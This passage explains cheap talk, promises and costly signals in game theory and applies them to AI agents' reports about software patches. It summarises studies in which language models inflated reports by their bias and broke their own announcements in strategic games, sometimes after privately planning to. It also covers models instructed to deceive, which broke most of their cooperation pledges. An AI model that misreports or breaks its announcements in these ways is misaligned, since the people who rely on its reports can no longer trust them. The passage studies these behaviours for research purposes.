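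Farrell's answer starts from the fact that people who talk to each other usually share a language, so a listener can understand a message even if he doesn't believe it. Suppose Rayco is ignoring everything Sally says in version 1, and she says "my ability is high". If Rayco believed her, Sally would gain if her ability were high and lose if it were low, so she has a reason to say it only if it is true. By Farrell's test, Rayco should therefore believe her, which rules out babbling.

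The test can also count against full disclosure. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for either task, or pay her more to be a manager who chooses between them.

| What Sally knows | Hired for job 1 | Hired for job 2 | Hired as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

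In one equilibrium, Sally reveals which task is efficient and Rayco hires her to do it. She has no reason to lie about the task, but she would rather say "I won't tell you", because Rayco would then hire her as manager. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco insists on treating those words as code for one of the tasks.

Farrell's test is too strict for the Crawford–Sobel model. Take the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.12, and suppose a sender announces that the state is above 0.593. A receiver that believed this would choose about 0.797. Every sender with a state above 0.593 prefers that to the receiver's equilibrium choice of 0.63, and every sender below it prefers what it already gets. The announcement therefore passes the test, and the test rejects the equilibrium. But three intervals aren't possible at this bias, so there is no better equilibrium to move to. In *Strategic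 Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) note that the test rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford–Sobel game whenever informative talk is possible.

In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel propose a milder condition, "no incentive to separate". A sender with the lowest possible state must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its state. At b = 0.12, that sender wants an action of 0.12, and a receiver who knew its state would choose 0. Babbling gives it 0.5, which is further from 0.12 than 0 is, so babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.13 and passes. Under a common technical assumption, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

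One justification for the condition is that some senders or receivers may follow fixed rules, such as always telling the truth. Another is that lying may slightly reduce the sender's payoff, and Kartik shows that even a tiny reduction leaves only the most informative equilibrium in the version of the model used here. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) derives the same equilibrium from a model of learning, provided that higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions. These results imply that babbling is unlikely between parties that share a language and some interests. They don't help a receiver whose sender is in Sally's position in version 2, where babbling is the only equilibrium.

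### What people do

In experiments, senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers trust messages more than they should. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had UCLA students play a simplified Crawford–Sobel game. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, and the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the state by d. No two students were paired more than once. The table shows the correlations between states and messages and between messages and actions, with the prediction of the most informative equilibrium first.

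| d | State and message: predicted, found | Message and action: predicted, found | Receiver's points: predicted, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 71.6, 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at d = 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, senders still revealed a good deal of information and receivers relied on it. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. They found no clear sign that it faded with practice, even over 31 rounds.

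It didn't benefit the receivers. At d = 4, a receiver that ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points, nearly 6 more than receivers earned. But the messages contained useful information. When the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. The best response to those frequencies was to choose 3, worth about 80 points, whereas taking the message literally was worth about 70. Receivers would have gained by discounting messages more heavily, but they needed to know how senders behaved to get the discount right.

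Cai and Wang explain the pattern by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes the message. A sender one step up names the action it wants, which is the state plus d, and a receiver one step up subtracts d. A sender two steps up expects the subtraction and exaggerates further, which at d = 4 means saying "9" in every state. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types or a similar one, and "9" was the most common message. A model in which people hold correct beliefs but make random mistakes also fitted the data fairly well, so the experiment doesn't establish why people overcommunicate.

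The finding itself is robust. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants. In their survey, Blume and colleagues report it in experiments with one sender and one receiver since the earliest studies, except for a recent one in which participants traded information in a market. In one game it was still strong after 40 rounds. In another experiment, senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort.

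The survey also describes an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which some senders could choose to be vague. A leader learned whether the return on a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and wanted a follower to contribute in the last two cases. The follower would have contributed if it couldn't tell those two apart, but not if it knew the return was intermediate. Leaders who could send only precise messages often lied in the intermediate case and said "high". Leaders who could also send vague messages used them in exactly that case, so a vague message should have revealed that the return was intermediate. Followers mostly failed to infer this. A receiver can learn something when a sender is vague where it is usually precise, even if the vague statement is true.

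### What language models do

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the sender's role of the Crawford–Sobel model and logged 39,569 messages. Four were chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each prompt gave the model the state, the bias and its own objective, and asked for one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed accuracy and honesty.

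The receiver was a statistical procedure, which the researchers call a decoder. It learned how to estimate the state from a message by using the same model's other messages. The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. They left Llama out of the pooled figures because it broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
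|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' reports revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. The models generally reported the state plus the bias rather than the true state, so a state of 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 became "0.62". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, which made almost no difference to how much the reports revealed.

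It is harder to say whether these messages were lies, because most were bare numbers, and "0.62" could be a false statement about the state or an open recommendation of the action the model had been told to prefer. Cai and Wang's one-step sender would send the same message. It would get the sender exactly its preferred action from a receiver that takes numbers literally, but it gained nothing here because the decoder had learned to undo the shift.

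In a further test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64%, and the four chat models almost never did. The hint made the senders worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The theory implies this result when the receiver adapts to whatever the sender does. At b = 0.01, for example, the sender's average loss is 0.0001 under full revelation and 0.0034 in the seven-interval equilibrium.

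So the reasoning models could produce the equilibrium, but none adopted it unprompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models were capable of it but not inclined to use it, and add that vagueness would have brought no benefit in this setting anyway. It is also unclear how far the models worked out the intervals themselves, because the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2%, and GPT-5.5 tended to reply with labels such as "Interval 9".

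A decoding error nearly led the researchers to report a very different result. Their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the state. That worked for bare numbers, but after the hint some messages said "Interval 7", which it read as 7, and others said "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as a sender with only two intervals and an information level of 0.17. With a separate rule for each message format, the measured information level rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers discovered the mistake by checking the wording of the messages directly, without a fitted model. Farrell's assumption that a shared language rules out incomprehension is reasonable for two people speaking English,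 but a receiver that is itself a program can misread a clear, true message.

### What a receiver can recover

A receiver that knows the sender adds a bias of 0.12 can subtract it from a report of 0.62 and recover the true state, 0.50. Without knowing the bias, it can't tell from a single report whether the sender is unbiased and the state is 0.62, or the sender is biased and the state is 0.50. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its best estimate is 0.56, which is wrong by 0.06 either way. With a record of past reports and outcomes, it could estimate the bias from the average gap between them, which is essentially what the decoder did.

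Even a gullible receiver does fairly well against this kind of sender. When b = 0.12, a receiver that takes every report literally has an average loss of 0.014. That is less than half the 0.035 that a fully rational receiver loses in the most informative equilibrium, where the sender is also fully rational.

This result requires a numerical scale that leaves room for the sender to exaggerate. If the scale stops at 1, every state above 0.88 produces the same report. With a yes-or-no report, a sender that exaggerates says "passed" for bad patches as well as good ones, and the receiver cannot tell from the report which are which. A receiver might therefore learn more by asking what share of tests passed than by asking whether the patch is ready.

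The correction also works only while the sender doesn't adjust its reports in response. The models in the benchmark sent each message without seeing how the receiver had used earlier ones. A sender that learned the receiver was subtracting 0.12 from its reports would have a reason to start adding 0.24.

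## Promises: messages about what the sender will do

When a sender reports that a patch passed its tests, the patch is already good or bad, and the receiver's beliefs can't change that. A sender can also announce what it is going to do. It can still change its mind after the announcement, and what it wants to do may depend on whether the receiver believes the announcement.

Suppose the sender promises to watch the installation and undo it if the patch turns out to be bad, which would cut the receiver's loss from 40 to 10. A receiver that was certain of this would have a reliance threshold of 10/20, or 0.5. That is below the prior probability of 0.6, so it would install the patch without any test report. If the sender keeps its promise with probability q, the average loss from a bad patch is 40 − 30q, and installing is worth

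0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (40 − 30q) = 12q − 10.

The receiver should therefore rely on the promise only if the sender would keep it more than five times in six.

### Announcements that commit the speaker

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to eat together. The town has some good restaurants and a worse one at the station. The table lists Susan's payoff first, then Roberto's, and omits a third good restaurant.

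| | Roberto: restaurant 1 | Roberto: restaurant 2 | Roberto: station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan: restaurant 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: restaurant 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: station | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Susan says, "I'm off to restaurant 2." The message is self-signalling, because she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. Roberto can also ask whether Susan will want to go to restaurant 2 if she thinks he believes her, a question that doesn't arise for a report of fact. She will, because she expects to find him there. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out when the listener believes it. This means that the announced action and the listener's best response to it form an equilibrium of the game without talk.

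If the two couldn't talk, they might both go to the station because it is the obvious meeting place, and get 1 each. If one of them announces a restaurant, both go there and get 3 each. It helps if only one of them speaks, since two credible announcements that name different restaurants would leave them unsure where to meet.

Promises fare worst in the prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin present as a choice of effort in a joint project.

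| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan's message "I will put in high effort" fails both tests. She wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, so she would send it even if she planned low effort. She also has no reason to follow through, because she gets 1 more from low effort whatever Roberto does. Roberto would choose low effort even if he believed her.

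The two tests disagree in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because Artemis does best to hunt stag if she thinks Calliope believes her. But it isn't self-signalling. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the message is not credible because Artemis would send it whatever she planned to do, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

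Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring about the stag hunt. They compare it to two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm wants the other to cut output regardless of its own plans, so by Aumann's argument the proposal should have no effect. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law.

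Their reply is a judgement about how people behave, not a proof, but the payoffs give it some support. Artemis should hunt stag if she thinks the probability that Calliope will do so is above 7/8. If she is confident that Calliope believes her, hunting rabbits would earn her 1 less than hunting stag. She has reason to say "stag" and then hunt rabbits only if she doubts that Calliope believed her. So the announcement can succeed or fail, depending on which outcome both hunters expect, and Aumann's argument shows that the words alone can't settle which it will be.

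If the sender earns its fee on installation and watching the server takes resources, its promise to undo a bad installation is like Susan's promise of high effort. The promise becomes self-committing if the sender would lose more by leaving a fault unrepaired than by repairing it.

### Promises between people

A selfish trustee in the trust game is also in Susan's position, so its promise to repay should have no effect. Between people, such promises do have an effect. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let either the trustor or the trustee, but not both, send the other a single message before a binary trust game. According to the *Supplement to "Promises and Partnership"* (2006), each player got 5 in some versions and 7 in others if the trustor declined. Messages from trustees significantly increased both trust and trustworthiness, while messages from trustors had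 no effect.

Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren, in *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, let both sides communicate in the investment game. Their 264 participants at the University of Minnesota each played ten times, each time with a different anonymous partner in another building. Both players started with 10 experimental dollars, each worth 10 cents. In some rounds they played without communicating. In others, the trustor proposed an amount to send and a share to return, and the trustee replied with the same proposal or a different one. In a third version, they chatted by text for a minute before exchanging proposals. Nothing they said or proposed was binding.

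| Communication | Average sent, out of 10 | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| None, in the first five rounds | 7.34 | 42.5% |
| Proposals only, after five silent rounds | 7.76 | 47.6% |
| Chat and proposals, after five silent rounds | 9.85 | 59.2% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because both groups had the same experience beforehand. Both differences between the groups are significant at the 1% level. Proposals alone increased the share returned in the first five rounds, but over the whole experiment neither amount differed significantly from the silent rounds.

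When the trustor had done its part, trustees kept 72% of the agreements they made by proposal alone and 85% of those they made after chatting. In the most popular agreement, the trustor sent all 10 and the trustee returned 20 of the resulting 30. Keeping it cost the trustee $2 in real money. After a chat, 85.1% of trustees kept it, so even if the others returned nothing, a trustor who sent 10 got back 17 on average. Without a chat, 67.1% kept it, which still made trusting profitable. A rate of 85% would just meet the five-in-six requirement for the patch promise, but how strangers behave with $2 at stake is weak evidence of how they would behave with more.

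No particular form of words seems to explain the effect. Trustees who gave an explicit assurance, such as "you have my word", returned about 7 percentage points more of what they received, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that the player could choose whether to send, and behaviour was much the same as when players could send nothing.

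### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that trustees keep promises to avoid guilt. A promise raises the trustor's expectations, and the trustee knows this and would feel guilty about disappointing the trustor. Trustees may instead have kept their promises because they worried about how they looked to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment that used a double-blind procedure to remove that concern. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

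Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, tested guilt against a simpler motive, a preference for keeping one's word. The two are hard to separate because a promise usually raises the other person's expectations. Vanberg separated them in a game where one player decides how much another gets. Some recipients had high expectations because a different player had made them a promise. Those expectations did not make the actual decision-maker more generous, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises. The results in *Broken Promises* mainly support guilt, so the question remains open.

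Either motive can make a promise self-committing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Susan gains 1 by choosing low effort, so she will keep her promise if breaking it would feel worse than losing 1. If the motive is guilt, how bad she would feel depends on how much she thinks Roberto is counting on her, so he can strengthen the promise by telling her that he is. If she cares about keeping her word, it matters that she made the promise herself. In that case, a receiver should be wary when the agent that promised to watch the server hands the job to another agent.

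### Whether language models do what they announce

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-shot games. Each prompt told the model what it had publicly announced, what the other players had announced, and that its goal was to maximise its payout. The models deviated from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm the group.

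These figures probably overstate how readily models break promises, because the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements. In most models, the reasoning that accompanied a deviation usually didn't mention that the model was going back on an announcement.

The models made their own announcements in a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

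How often the models' actions differed from their announcements depended heavily on the game. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each player's own effort reduces their payoff. An announced effort level is self-committing because the speaker does best to match it if the others do. Claude followed its announcement in all 1,000 cases, while GPT-5.2 did not follow its own in 15.3%. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate by ordering the cheap dish is therefore not self-committing, and GPT-5.2 acted against its announcements 96.7% of the time.

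The theory explains less of what the other models did. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing "expensive" and ordering "cheap", the opposite of what GPT-5.2 did. Agents in groups of Llama agents therefore earned almost 3 each, while those in groups of GPT-5.2 agents earned 2. A receiver shouldn't take announcements literally when the sender often breaks them, but the sender isn't necessarily exploiting anyone.

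In the games where agents broke the most announcements, over 90% of the breaks already appeared in their private plans. The prompt asked the models to plan an action and an announcement together, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely acknowledged deviating. The plans are also generated text and may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

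In mixed groups, an agent that believes such announcements can earn much less than the others. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while Claude and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive one. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama's average fell to −0.10 when it made its announcement last, after hearing all the others.

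Instructions can also determine whether a model keeps its promises. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran 30-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Gemma-3-12B with different hidden instructions. Copies told to be benevolent broke none of their pledges to cooperate, copies with neutral instructions broke 1.1%, and copies told to deceive broke 84%. The 84% figure mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The model wrote each message after choosing its action for the round, so some of these pledges were closer to false reports than to broken promises.

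The researchers reversed 10% of actions at random, so a player couldn't be sure whether the other had meant to defect. Messages helped honest players in this game. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 when it could communicate and 0.09 when it couldn't. But in a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, messages helped the deceiver. With messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round instead of 3.76, while each benevolent agent earned 1.38 instead of 2.14. A player can stop cooperating with a single partner who lies, but the benevolent agents couldn't exclude the deceptive one from the shared resource.

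A promise can also fail because the sender is unable to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that LLM agents make without the means to carry them out. An agent that stops running when its session ends can't watch a server overnight, even if its promise is sincere. In the patch example, q is therefore the probability that the sender is both willing and able to keep its promise. The receiver may be able to check the sender's ability before relying on the promise.

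### Steadier play

Two other studies report that messages make language models more predictable, which doesn't mean that the models keep their promises. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in six settings, such as business or international relations. In some games, the players exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. They measured how far the average cooperation rate deviated from a smooth trend. Messages reduced this deviation in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, and 17 reductions were statistically significant.

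In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) extended the work to four games and 19,200 pairs of players. On average, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced these changes in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and significantly increased them in five.

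Much of the reduction came from two models that usually alternated between actions when there were no messages. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action 94.4% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 91.7%, whereas tossing a coin would give 50%. Both alternated even in a game where one action was always better. Messages lowered the rate by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 for Falcon 3 7B.

The researchers also replayed recorded decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching about as much as the real message. Attributing the irrelevant text to the partner increased switching in all four models, so the content of a partner's message matters. But some of the reduction in switching comes from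 having any text at all, and that part isn't evidence that the models believed each other.

Messages led players to choose the mutually beneficial pair of actions 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game. But neither stability measure compares what a player announced with what it did. A player that promised to cooperate and then defected in every round would count as perfectly stable. GPT-5.2 came close to this in the diner's dilemma, where it broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round.

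Agents can also start announcing their actions honestly without changing what they do. When Shi and colleagues had Claude and GPT-5.2 agents play the diner's dilemma together, about nine in ten announced "cheap" in the first round and ordered "expensive". By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced "expensive". Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while each agent's payoff stayed at 2.

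## Signals that are costly to fake

An agent that can't watch a server overnight can promise to do so as easily as one that can. A receiver learns more by asking for something that is easy for suitable senders and hard for unsuitable ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses this idea to explain why employers might pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful. Employers can see a worker's education but not their ability. If able workers find studying easier, they will do more of it, and employers can infer ability from education.

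### A trial task

Suppose the receiver wants an agent to maintain its software and can't tell capable applicants from incapable ones. Winning the job is worth 8 to either kind. The receiver sets a trial task and hires whoever completes it. Completing the task uses time and computing power worth 2 to a capable agent, but 12 to an incapable one because it needs many more attempts. A capable agent gains 6 by taking the task, and an incapable one would lose 4. Only capable agents take it, so this is a separating equilibrium, and the receiver can rely on the result even if the task produces nothing useful.

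Now suppose a new tool lowers the incapable agent's cost to 6. It would gain 2 by taking the task, so both kinds of agent take it, and completing it no longer distinguishes them. This is called pooling, and the receiver's decision now depends on its prior belief. Suppose, as with the patch, that the receiver gains 10 from hiring a capable agent and loses 40 from hiring an incapable one. If 90% of applicants are capable, it can keep hiring everyone who completes the task.

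If only 60% are capable, hiring them all would lose 10 on average. In one equilibrium, three in eight incapable agents take the task, and the receiver hires three-quarters of those who complete it. An incapable agent's chance of the job is then worth 6, the same as the cost of the task, and 80% of those who complete the task are capable, which is the receiver's threshold. Neither side therefore gains by changing.

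### Single crossing

The receiver could also set a longer task. Suppose the cost is proportional to length and the original task has length 1. With the new tool, a task of length 2 costs a capable agent 4 and an incapable one 12, so only capable agents take it. Any length between 4/3 and 4 has this effect. Below 4/3, incapable agents take the task too, and above 4, nobody does.

A longer task works because each extra unit of length costs an incapable agent more. The general requirement is the single-crossing condition. Write U(t, s, a) for the payoff of a sender of type t that sends signal s and gets response a. As Sobel states the condition, for any higher signal s′ and more able type t′,

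if U(t, s′, a′) ≥ U(t, s, a), then U(t′, s′, a′) > U(t′, s, a).

Under the single-crossing condition, if a less able sender would accept a more demanding signal in return for better treatment, a more able sender would strictly prefer to accept it. The name comes from a graph whose curves show the combinations of signal and treatment that leave each type equally well off, where a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other at most once. In the example, a capable agent will accept one more unit of length for an extra 25 percentage points' chance of the job, while an incapable agent would need an extra 75.

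Since many lengths work, there are many separating equilibria. Sobel treats the least costly one as the benchmark. There, the least able type does what it would do if the receiver knew its type, and each higher type sends the least costly signal that the type below wouldn't copy. In this example, the capable agent does a task of length 4/3, at a cost of about 2.7.

There is also a reason to expect an equilibrium close to the least costly one. Suppose receivers expect a task of length 3, and an applicant completes one of length 2 instead. That would have cost an incapable agent 12, more than the job is worth, so the receiver should conclude that the applicant is capable. Game theorists call this reasoning the intuitive criterion. Even in the least costly equilibrium, though, a capable agent incurs a cost of 2.7 to get a job it would have got at no cost if the receiver could see its ability.

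### Handicaps and waste

From 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that honest signals have to be wasteful, a view that became known as the handicap principle. On this account, a peacock's tail is reliable evidence of quality because it makes survival harder. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how the idea was heavily criticized until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it. In Grafen's model, growing a slightly larger ornament harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that honesty "necessitates waste", and most biologists accepted Zahavi's view.

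The trial task shows that a signal can be reliable without being costly to honest senders. An incapable agent stays away because the task would cost it 12, more than the 8 it would gain. The capable agent's cost of 2 plays no part in deterring the incapable one, and the task would separate the two kinds just as well if that cost were zero. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, made the same point with a deliberately extreme model in which signalling any quality up to one's own is free and signalling more is fatal. Every animal then signals its true quality at no cost. They also proved that when costs rise smoothly, the cost of honest signals can be arbitrarily close to zero, provided costs rise steeply enough just above the true quality.

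Penn and Számadó trace the positive costs in Grafen's model to a separate assumption, that the signals of the lowest-quality males cost nothing. That assumption may be realistic, but honesty doesn't depend on it. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) derived the full range of costs that honest signals can have in models of this type, and found that it includes negative costs. The result of the trial task would still be informative if a capable agent enjoyed the task or learned something from it.

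*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested two rival hypotheses on people in the laboratory. The first was that a cost to high-quality senders is enough to make signals honest. The second, which the results supported, was that the trade-off between costs and benefits must differ between high- and low-quality senders.

Some honest signals are still wasteful. When a chick begs for food, the main danger may be attracting a predator, and that risk is the same whether the chick is hungry or full. Begging can still be honest because food is worth more to a hungry chick, but Lachmann and colleagues agree that the honest chick has to take the risk. Honest signals can avoid such waste only where something penalizes false signals more than true ones.

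### Penalties for false signals

In some species, other animals punish false signals. Male sparrows have black bibs whose size indicates fighting ability, and a large bib takes few resources to grow. But other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues attribute the difference from peacocks to what the receiver can check. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, whereas a peahen choosing a mate can't observe his genetic quality until much later, if at all. They therefore expect signals to be costly to produce only when interests differ and the receiver can't verify the claim.

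In language, as with the sparrow's bib, the cost of a false signal has to come from how others respond. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food by naming an item and a number, such as "goat, two". If saying "two" cost enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, it would cost too much for a man who needs two apples. The cost therefore has to depend on the whole statement, and listeners can impose it by punishing false statements. They needn't punish every falsehood. A buyer who learns that a car does 20 miles per gallon will be angry if the dealer claimed 30, but probably not if the dealer claimed 10.

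Reporting that a patch "passed" takes the same effort as reporting that it "failed". If the receiver wants false reports to be more costly than true ones, it usually has to impose that cost itself.

### Lying costs and exaggeration

In the cheap-talk game, a receiver that subtracts 0.12 from every report gives the sender a reason to add 0.24. A cost of lying can stop this escalation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost that grows with the distance between the sender's claim and the truth. The cost might come from audits, the effort of falsifying the figures, or a dislike of lying. As evidence of such a dislike, Kartik cites experiments by Gneezy and others in which messages were free to send. It would also help to explain why the students in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed more than the theory predicted.

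A simple case shows how the race ends. As before, ω is the true state, a is the receiver's action and b is the sender's bias. Let m be the state that the sender reports, and let k measure how much lying costs:

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω)².

If the receiver subtracts c from every report, the sender does best to exaggerate by (b + c)/(1 + k). The receiver's correction is accurate only if c equals that amount, which gives

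c = b/k.

With b at 0.12 and k at 1, the sender adds 0.12, the receiver subtracts 0.12, and neither has a reason to change. If lying costs half as much, the exaggeration doubles to 0.24. If lying is free, no value of c is stable, because the sender keeps exaggerating more and the receiver keeps subtracting more.

The receiver isn't deceived in this equilibrium, but the sender still exaggerates and incurs a penalty for it. If the sender told the truth, the receiver would still subtract 0.12 and choose an action that was too low.

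This solution assumes a scale with no upper limit. On Kartik's scale from 0 to 1, a sender near the top has no room to exaggerate. So in the equilibria Kartik studies, each low state leads to its own inflated report, while senders with high states share the highest messages. Some senders share messages however costly lying is, but almost none do when k is very large.

The shape of the penalty for exaggerating matters as well as its size. With a squared penalty, the first small exaggeration is penalized very little, so the sender always exaggerates slightly. If the penalty is instead proportional to the exaggeration, at a rate of at least 2b (0.24 here), a sender that the receiver takes at its word would lose by exaggerating at all. It would therefore tell the truth and never incur the penalty. In the animal models, the same steep rise just above the truth keeps the cost of honest signals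 low.

### Deposits

A receiver can create such a penalty by asking for a deposit. The sender puts down an amount D with each report of "passed" and forfeits it if the receiver finds that the report was false. Let G be what the sender gains from a false report, and d the probability that the receiver detects it. Lying doesn't pay if

d × D ≥ G.

If the gain is 5 and the detection probability d is 0.25, the deposit must be at least 5/0.25 = 20. This value of d fits the earlier case in which only one bad patch in four causes trouble that the receiver can trace. If the sender also loses its gain when detected, it keeps the 5 only three times in four, and a deposit of 15 is enough. Audits could raise d and reduce the required deposit, but they also cost money.

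An honest sender forfeits its deposit D only if the receiver makes a mistake. If the receiver wrongly judges a true report to be false with probability f, an honest sender expects to lose fD on each report. If f is 0.05 and D is 20, the expected loss is 1 per report. Honest senders bear this loss at first, though they may pass it on to receivers by charging more. Lachmann and colleagues describe the same problem among sparrows. If birds often misread each other's bibs, they will have many harmful fights even when every bib is accurate.

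False convictions also limit how large the deposit can be. If the sender also gains 5 when a good patch is installed, it will truthfully report "passed" only if its expected loss, fD, is no more than 5. The deposit must therefore lie between G/d and G/f, here 20 and 100. At a deposit of 20, a sender that reports "passed" loses 1 on average if the report is true and 5 if it is false. These expected losses play the same role as the two costs of the trial task. If the receiver convicts true reports as often as false ones, the losses are equal and no deposit can separate honest senders from liars.

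The condition doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. When an honest sender's tests miss one bad patch in five, about 12% of the patches that pass are bad, and the sender loses roughly another 0.6 per report for faults it didn't know about. If the receiver keeps forfeited deposits, it gains 20 from every conviction, even a wrong one, so a neutral party should judge the report. Some protocols have AI agents stake money on their conduct in this way.

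### When AI makes a costly signal cheap

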